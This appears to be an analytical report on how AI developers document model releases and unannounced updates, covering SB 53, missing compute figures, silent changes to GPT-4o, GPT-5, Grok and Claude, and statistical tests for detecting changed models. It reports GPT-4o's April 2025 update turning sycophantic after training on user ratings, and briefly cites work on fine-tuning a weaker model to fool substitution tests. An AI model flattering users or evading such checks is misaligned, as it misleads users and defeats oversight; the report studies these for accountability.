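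OpenAI also revises cards after publication. On April 24, 2025, after releasing o3 and o4-mini, it added a section on chain-of-thought tests to their card. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added explanations to the section on alignment, or whether the model does what its developer and users intend. It clarified which tests it had built after training and how the honeypot test related to the Hugging Face incident. It also warned that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable everywhere.

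Such revisions may correct or explain the original tests without changing the model, so the date on a card can be later than the latest change to the model, or earlier than the latest change to the card. The change log in the Astra card shows when the card was changed, but readers also need to know which version of the model the figures describe.

### Did SB 53 change what OpenAI publishes?

OpenAI was already publishing full cards for some releases before SB 53 took effect. It published them for o3 and o4-mini in the same week that it declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later had its own card. The sequence from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI went from no card to an addendum to a full card, is therefore weak evidence of the law's effect, since the change disappears if those other releases are used for the comparison.

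The models also became more dangerous during this period. GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model with a High rating for cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra its first rated Critical, and GPT-6.2 Astra its first public release rated High for self-improvement. Even without a new law, OpenAI had good reasons to publish more about each of them, including its own framework, customers' questions and, after July 2026, the attention that followed the attack on Hugging Face. EU enforcement of the AI Act began in August, which is another possible reason OpenAI published more about its autumn releases.

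SB 53 applies only to general-purpose models, but OpenAI also publishes cards for products that the law almost certainly doesn't cover, such as a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. A card for a point release therefore doesn't show that OpenAI thought the law required it.

A reference to SB 53 in a card would be better evidence that the company was using the card to comply, but the company might have published the same card anyway. The law could also have changed what a card contained without affecting whether the company published it. For example, a company might add a paragraph on outside evaluators to a card it had always planned to publish. Detecting such a change would require comparing cards for similar models from before and after January 2026 item by item, and sufficiently similar models are hard to find.

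OpenAI's record can't be generalized to the whole industry either. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are subject to the same legal wording, but their frameworks treat updates differently, and a company that had published less before 2026 would have had more room to change its practices.

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations could help test whether the law affects documentation. If it does, companies should have started documenting modified models above the threshold more thoroughly, while documenting smaller models about as they did before. Someone would first have to sort the models into those two groups.

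### The missing compute figures

SB 53 doesn't require a company to publish the number of operations it used to train a model, although that number determines whether the model is covered. In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk report the figure to the Commission, but the public doesn't see it. Companies rarely publish it voluntarily. In the o3 and o4-mini system card, OpenAI described the sources and filtering of the training data but gave no compute figure, and the GPT-5.1 addendum has none either.

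Outsiders can try to estimate training compute, as Epoch AI did for Grok-3, but a rough estimate only helps if it is far from the threshold. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, it would have to be above 3×10^26 to show that a model is covered, or below about 3.3×10^25 to show that it isn't. The answer may be fairly clear for a leading flagship, but estimates for cheaper models can easily fall between those figures.

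Prices allow a rough comparison of the models' training compute. In the GPT-6.1 Sol announcement, OpenAI listed input prices per million tokens of $10 for GPT-6 Astra, $2 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $0.10 for GPT-6 Luna. If price were proportional to the number of parameters a model uses for each token, and OpenAI had trained all three on the same amount of data, then by the usual formula, 6*ND*, Sol would have taken a fifth of Astra's training compute and Luna a hundredth. Sol would be a frontier model if Astra took more than 5×10^26 operations, but Luna only if Astra took more than 10^28.

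Both assumptions are weak. Prices also reflect profit margins, discounts and more efficient hardware, and developers often train small models on more data relative to their size. If OpenAI had trained Luna on five times as much data as Astra, Luna would pass the threshold if Astra's training took more than 2×10^27 operations. If it had instead made Luna by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left, the larger model's training would probably count toward the threshold too, and an outsider could infer almost nothing from the price.

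An outsider can see a large gain in ability in GPT-6.1 Sol but can't tell whether the law required a report. The same would be true if a company released a model like GPT-4.1 without a card and called it "not a frontier model". The Attorney General could demand the figure in an investigation, but would need a reason to start one.

California could fix this by requiring companies to state, for each model they release, whether its training compute is above 10^26 operations, without giving the exact figure. Companies already have to work this out to know whether they must publish a report. Competitors would learn very little about how a company trained its model, and outsiders would know when to expect a report.

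## Updates made without a new model name

Developers also retrain and reconfigure models without renaming them, so readers have no new name to look up, as they would with a point release. Sometimes users notice the change before the company explains it. Such a change is a silent update if the developer doesn't document it at the time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses a similar definition, which covers an undisclosed change to a safety classifier or to the routing between models, even if the weights stay the same.

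### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By May 2025, a year after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI had made five major updates to the version in ChatGPT without renaming it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update involves new post-training and often combines many small adjustments tested separately. OpenAI rolled out the sycophantic update on April 24 and 25.

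The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several signals, and the weight of each signal determines which answers the training favours. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

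Here is an invented example of how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have *w* times the weight of the main signal, the totals are 0.8 + 0.3*w* and 0.6 + 0.9*w*, so the flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds one third. OpenAI didn't publish its real weights. In a shorter post earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had said only that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

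OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the company had no pre-launch test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the new version anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

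The A/B test was a particularly weak check on this update because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also just used to train the model. A model trained on those ratings would likely do well on them even if its answers were no better.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong with the model. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours.

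OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't announced the update proactively, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, whether subtle or not, and to explain their known limitations. Near the end of the same post, however, OpenAI says only that it will "try to" communicate subtle changes that "can meaningfully change how people interact with ChatGPT". Under this weaker promise, OpenAI must again judge in advance which changes matter, as it failed to do correctly in April. Neither promise commits the company to publishing test results or covers models that programmers use through the API.

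### GPT-5's update on sensitive conversations

OpenAI documented a later update much more fully. On October 3, 2025, it changed GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. On October 27, it published a system card addendum comparing the new version with the one from August 15. OpenAI said in a companion post, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced undesired responses by 65 to 80 percent.

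The gains in the addendum are larger still. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3 to 92.6 percent on difficult conversations with users who showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7 to 97.6 percent on conversations about emotional dependence. Failures therefore fell by about 90 and 95 percent. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which gives a new version an advantage and probably explains part of the difference.

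OpenAI also reported that some results got worse. The score for avoiding extremist content fell from 93.3 to 92.5 percent. On a set of factual questions, accuracy fell from 46 to 44 percent and the hallucination rate rose from 49 to 52 percent. These declines are small, but they would matter to a business that used the model to look up facts. The business could not have learned of them from the model's name.

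The addendum has no section on severe risks such as cyberattacks and doesn't explain the omission. It also appeared 24 days after the update, and until then people using the new version couldn't read its scores. Still, it identifies both versions by date, so a researcher can work out which one an old conversation came from.

The update also affected how OpenAI tested later models. In the GPT-5.1 addendum, OpenAI confirmed that it now tested for mental health and emotional reliance as part of its review before deployment. OpenAI has since documented other updates made without a new model name, including the August 2026 change to GPT-5.6 Sol. But a company has more reason to write up an update that fixed a problem than one that caused a problem, so the documented updates are probably not representative.

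### Changes to Grok's system prompt

A company can also change a chatbot's behaviour without any training. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt on three occasions in 2025. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin explained one of these changes in a post on X, and company accounts explained the other two there. Two of the changes were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update. Posts can reach users quickly, but a customer who later consults the model's card may never see them.

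xAI gave no official explanation for another apparent change that autumn. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a test of whether chatbots would validate ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025 the web version of Grok 4 gave scores ranging from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later its scores were all between 70 and 75. Through the API, the average was 24.8 both times. On November 7 Elon Musk reposted a claim, attributed to people inside xAI, that the company had updated Grok's system prompts.

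Retraining is an unlikely cause because the API results didn't change, and new weights would probably have affected both the API and the web app. A new system prompt could explain the change, but so could an update to a search tool or another part of the web app. People who tested only the API would have missed it.

### Three serving faults in Claude

In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude got worse answers because of three faults in the systems that run the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 17, 2025) explains them in unusual detail.

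The first fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's routing system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. About 30 percent of the people who used the coding tool Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a much worse experience than average.

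On August 25 Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers, and a few users who asked questions in English received answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. Around the same time, the company deployed new code for choosing the next token. The code exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. The model was supposed to choose from a list of the most probable next tokens, but the fault sometimes removed the most probable one.

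Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints didn't point to one cause. Anthropic posted short notices on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), during the investigation, including two on September 12. It published the full account 43 days after the first fault began.

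Anthropic made the model worse by accident, so a rule requiring documentation before an update wouldn't have helped. Users needed prompt notice once the company knew, and a way to tell which of their results the faults had affected. The repair also changed the model's behaviour slightly, and Anthropic warned that a few customers might want to readjust a setting that controls how the model chooses words.

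Anthropic also stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't verify that from the model's answers alone, because a deliberate reduction in quality and an accidental fault can look the same.

### Safeguards and access

Different model names sometimes indicate different safeguards rather than different weights. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with two levels of safeguards. Customers can tell from the name which protections they are getting, but might wrongly assume that the two models were trained separately. Test results for the model's underlying abilities should apply to both, but refusal rates need separate figures.

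OpenAI intends to loosen GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity safeguards for selected users while keeping the model's name. If the refusal scores in Astra's system card of September 3, 2026 were measured with the standard safeguards, they will overstate how often the model refuses these users. OpenAI could fix this by publishing a second set of scores for the looser safeguards, along with the rules for which users qualify.

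OpenAI has documented changes to safeguards and access before, in its revised GPT-5.5 card and its second card for GPT-5.6.

### Early evidence of drift

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of changes in a deployed model, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. It found large differences in how they handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. OpenAI hadn't disclosed when or how it updated the models.

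Interpreting such differences requires knowing how much a model's answers vary when the model has not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a check from the 2023 study, in which Chen and his co-authors repeated their questions to the same version. The answers differed 2.8 percent of the time in one case and 7.0 percent in another. A difference of a few percentage points between March and June could therefore be chance.

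Critics objected that the study confused behaviour with capability. If every number in a test is prime, a model that switches from always answering "prime" to always answering "composite" drops from 100 percent to zero, although it couldn't recognise primes in either version. Similarly, a model may write correct code but surround it with formatting marks that make an automatic checker reject it. The critics are right that such scores can't prove a loss of capability, but the change in behaviour is already a problem for a customer whose software depends on the old format.

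### Cases from 2026

Recent studies have found similar changes, though some are more reliable than others. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared API tests from mid-August and early October 2025 and found large changes in how ChatGPT-5 handled long personal conversations. The August results came from an existing benchmark, so differences in how the two groups ran their tests might explain some of the changes.

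Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated the same experiment over 13 months, using 248,400 API calls. AI models acted as investors, choosing which startups to fund and how much to give them. Facchini varied each founder's gender, origin and university to see whether those details changed the decision. By September 2026, providers had retired two of the four models audited a year earlier, and a third was no longer available through the same route. The fourth still had its old identifier and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk by about a fifth.

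Organisations rely on such audits long after the test. New York City, for instance, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini found no notice period for model changes longer than six months, and some providers promised no notice at all. In both cases that Facchini could check, the provider did not give the notice it had promised.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) claims that OpenAI silently changed a dated GPT-4o snapshot. The experiment used the snapshot to evaluate other outputs. The measured effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The difference is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the weights changed, because a broken script, or answers that the script could no longer read, could also produce exactly zero every time.

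### Testing whether a service still runs the same model

Statistical tests can detect smaller changes than benchmarks can, and they don't require questions with known answers. The tester collects outputs from the service and from a reference, then calculates whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. The reference can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date.

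*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a service's answers with reference answers to the same prompt by counting how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If *a* is the average number of matches between two reference answers, *b* the average between two answers from the service, and *c* the average between one of each, the test calculates *a* + *b* − 2*c*. The published version also rescales the counts. With averages of 20, 22 and 15, the result is 12. If both sets came from the same model, it would be close to zero. To find out how large a value chance could produce, the tester can shuffle the two sets together, split them again and repeat the calculation many times.

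With 10 answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4 percent of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The alterations included lower numerical precision and hidden watermarks in the text. The test was much worse at detecting a modest reduction in precision from 32 to 16 bits.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect changes. Some APIs return log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each of several possible tokens. The researchers' test sent the letter "x", requested one token, and compared the average log probabilities from two periods. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They created 58 altered versions of each of five small models and measured how well the test separated altered models from originals, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.915, while the test by Gao and colleagues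 scored 0.670.

The main drawback of relying on log probabilities is that only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach returned them (an endpoint is one model as served by one company). *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't need them. The test looks for prompts on which two possible first words are almost equally likely. With randomness at its lowest setting, a model usually gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it varies between the two. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which only one of the words appears.

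One such prompt isn't enough, because an unchanged model that chooses each word half the time will give three identical samples 25 percent of the time (2 × (1/2)³), and the tester might wrongly conclude that the tie had broken. The researchers therefore used five prompts where they could and counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

| Test | What the tester needs | Cost | Results on commercial services |
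|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Text from the service and a trusted reference | Under $1 per audit | 11 of 31 endpoints serving Llama models differed from Meta's published weights |
| Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025 | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints in just over four months |
| Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026 | The first word of each answer | About $2.20 a year for hourly checks | 8 lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days |

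The yearly costs assume OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The researchers could match only one of the eight changes in the last row directly to a public changelog, in which the hosting company Together AI recorded redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Two others may have been part of a similar switch. The other five had no known explanation.

Most of the evidence concerns companies that host other developers' open-weight models. In the 2025 study, 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected such models. The researchers found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, including a dated GPT-4o snapshot they tracked from June to December. During those months, OpenAI updated the default model in ChatGPT at least once, on October 3. Programmers who use dated snapshots therefore seem to get considerably more stable models than people who use the app, at least from OpenAI.

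When the researchers asked companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Other recent tests are designed to detect a seller secretly substituting a cheaper model. *KBF* (2026) describes one based on the limits of what a model knows, which caught all 155 substitutions tried and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With so few comparisons, a test with a true false-alarm rate of 17 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of raising no false alarms. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) addresses the harder case in which a seller replaces the model for only some requests. It also cites work showing that a weaker model can be fine-tuned to fool such tests.

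These methods protect customers from intermediaries, but they are less useful when a developer changes its own model. If the developer's official API is the reference, the reference changes too, so the tester needs outputs saved before the change. *You've Changed* (2025) takes this approach, comparing linguistic features of text that a service produced at different times.

### What the tests miss

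A test that sends harmless prompts to an API can't find every silent update. For example, if a company replaced a classifier that blocks requests for hacking help, the model's answer to a prompt like the letter "x" wouldn't change. To detect the replacement, a tester would have to keep sending requests close to what the classifier blocks, which might breach the company's terms of use. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers had terms that restricted benchmarking, or restricted competitive use in ways that could discourage outside testing.

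Developers can also make the cheap tests harder to run, intentionally or not. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers. The single-token test no longer worked there, but it still worked through OpenAI's own API.

A positive result shows that the outputs changed, but not whether the company retrained the model, moved it to other chips or introduced a bug. Someone deciding whether the change needed new documentation would still have to ask the company.

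Better version records would help more than better statistics. Abraham and Bucknall scored the nine developers on how well they disclose changes after release, and the average was 16.4 out of 37. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, but only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of its model since May 2024. One researcher scored the developers and the other checked the evidence, so individual scores may be debatable.

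Abraham and Bucknall's most important result doesn't depend much on the scoring: they found no developer that lets an outsider match an API response to the safety tests of the exact version that produced it. Even a customer who has read the right system card can't confirm that it describes the model now answering.
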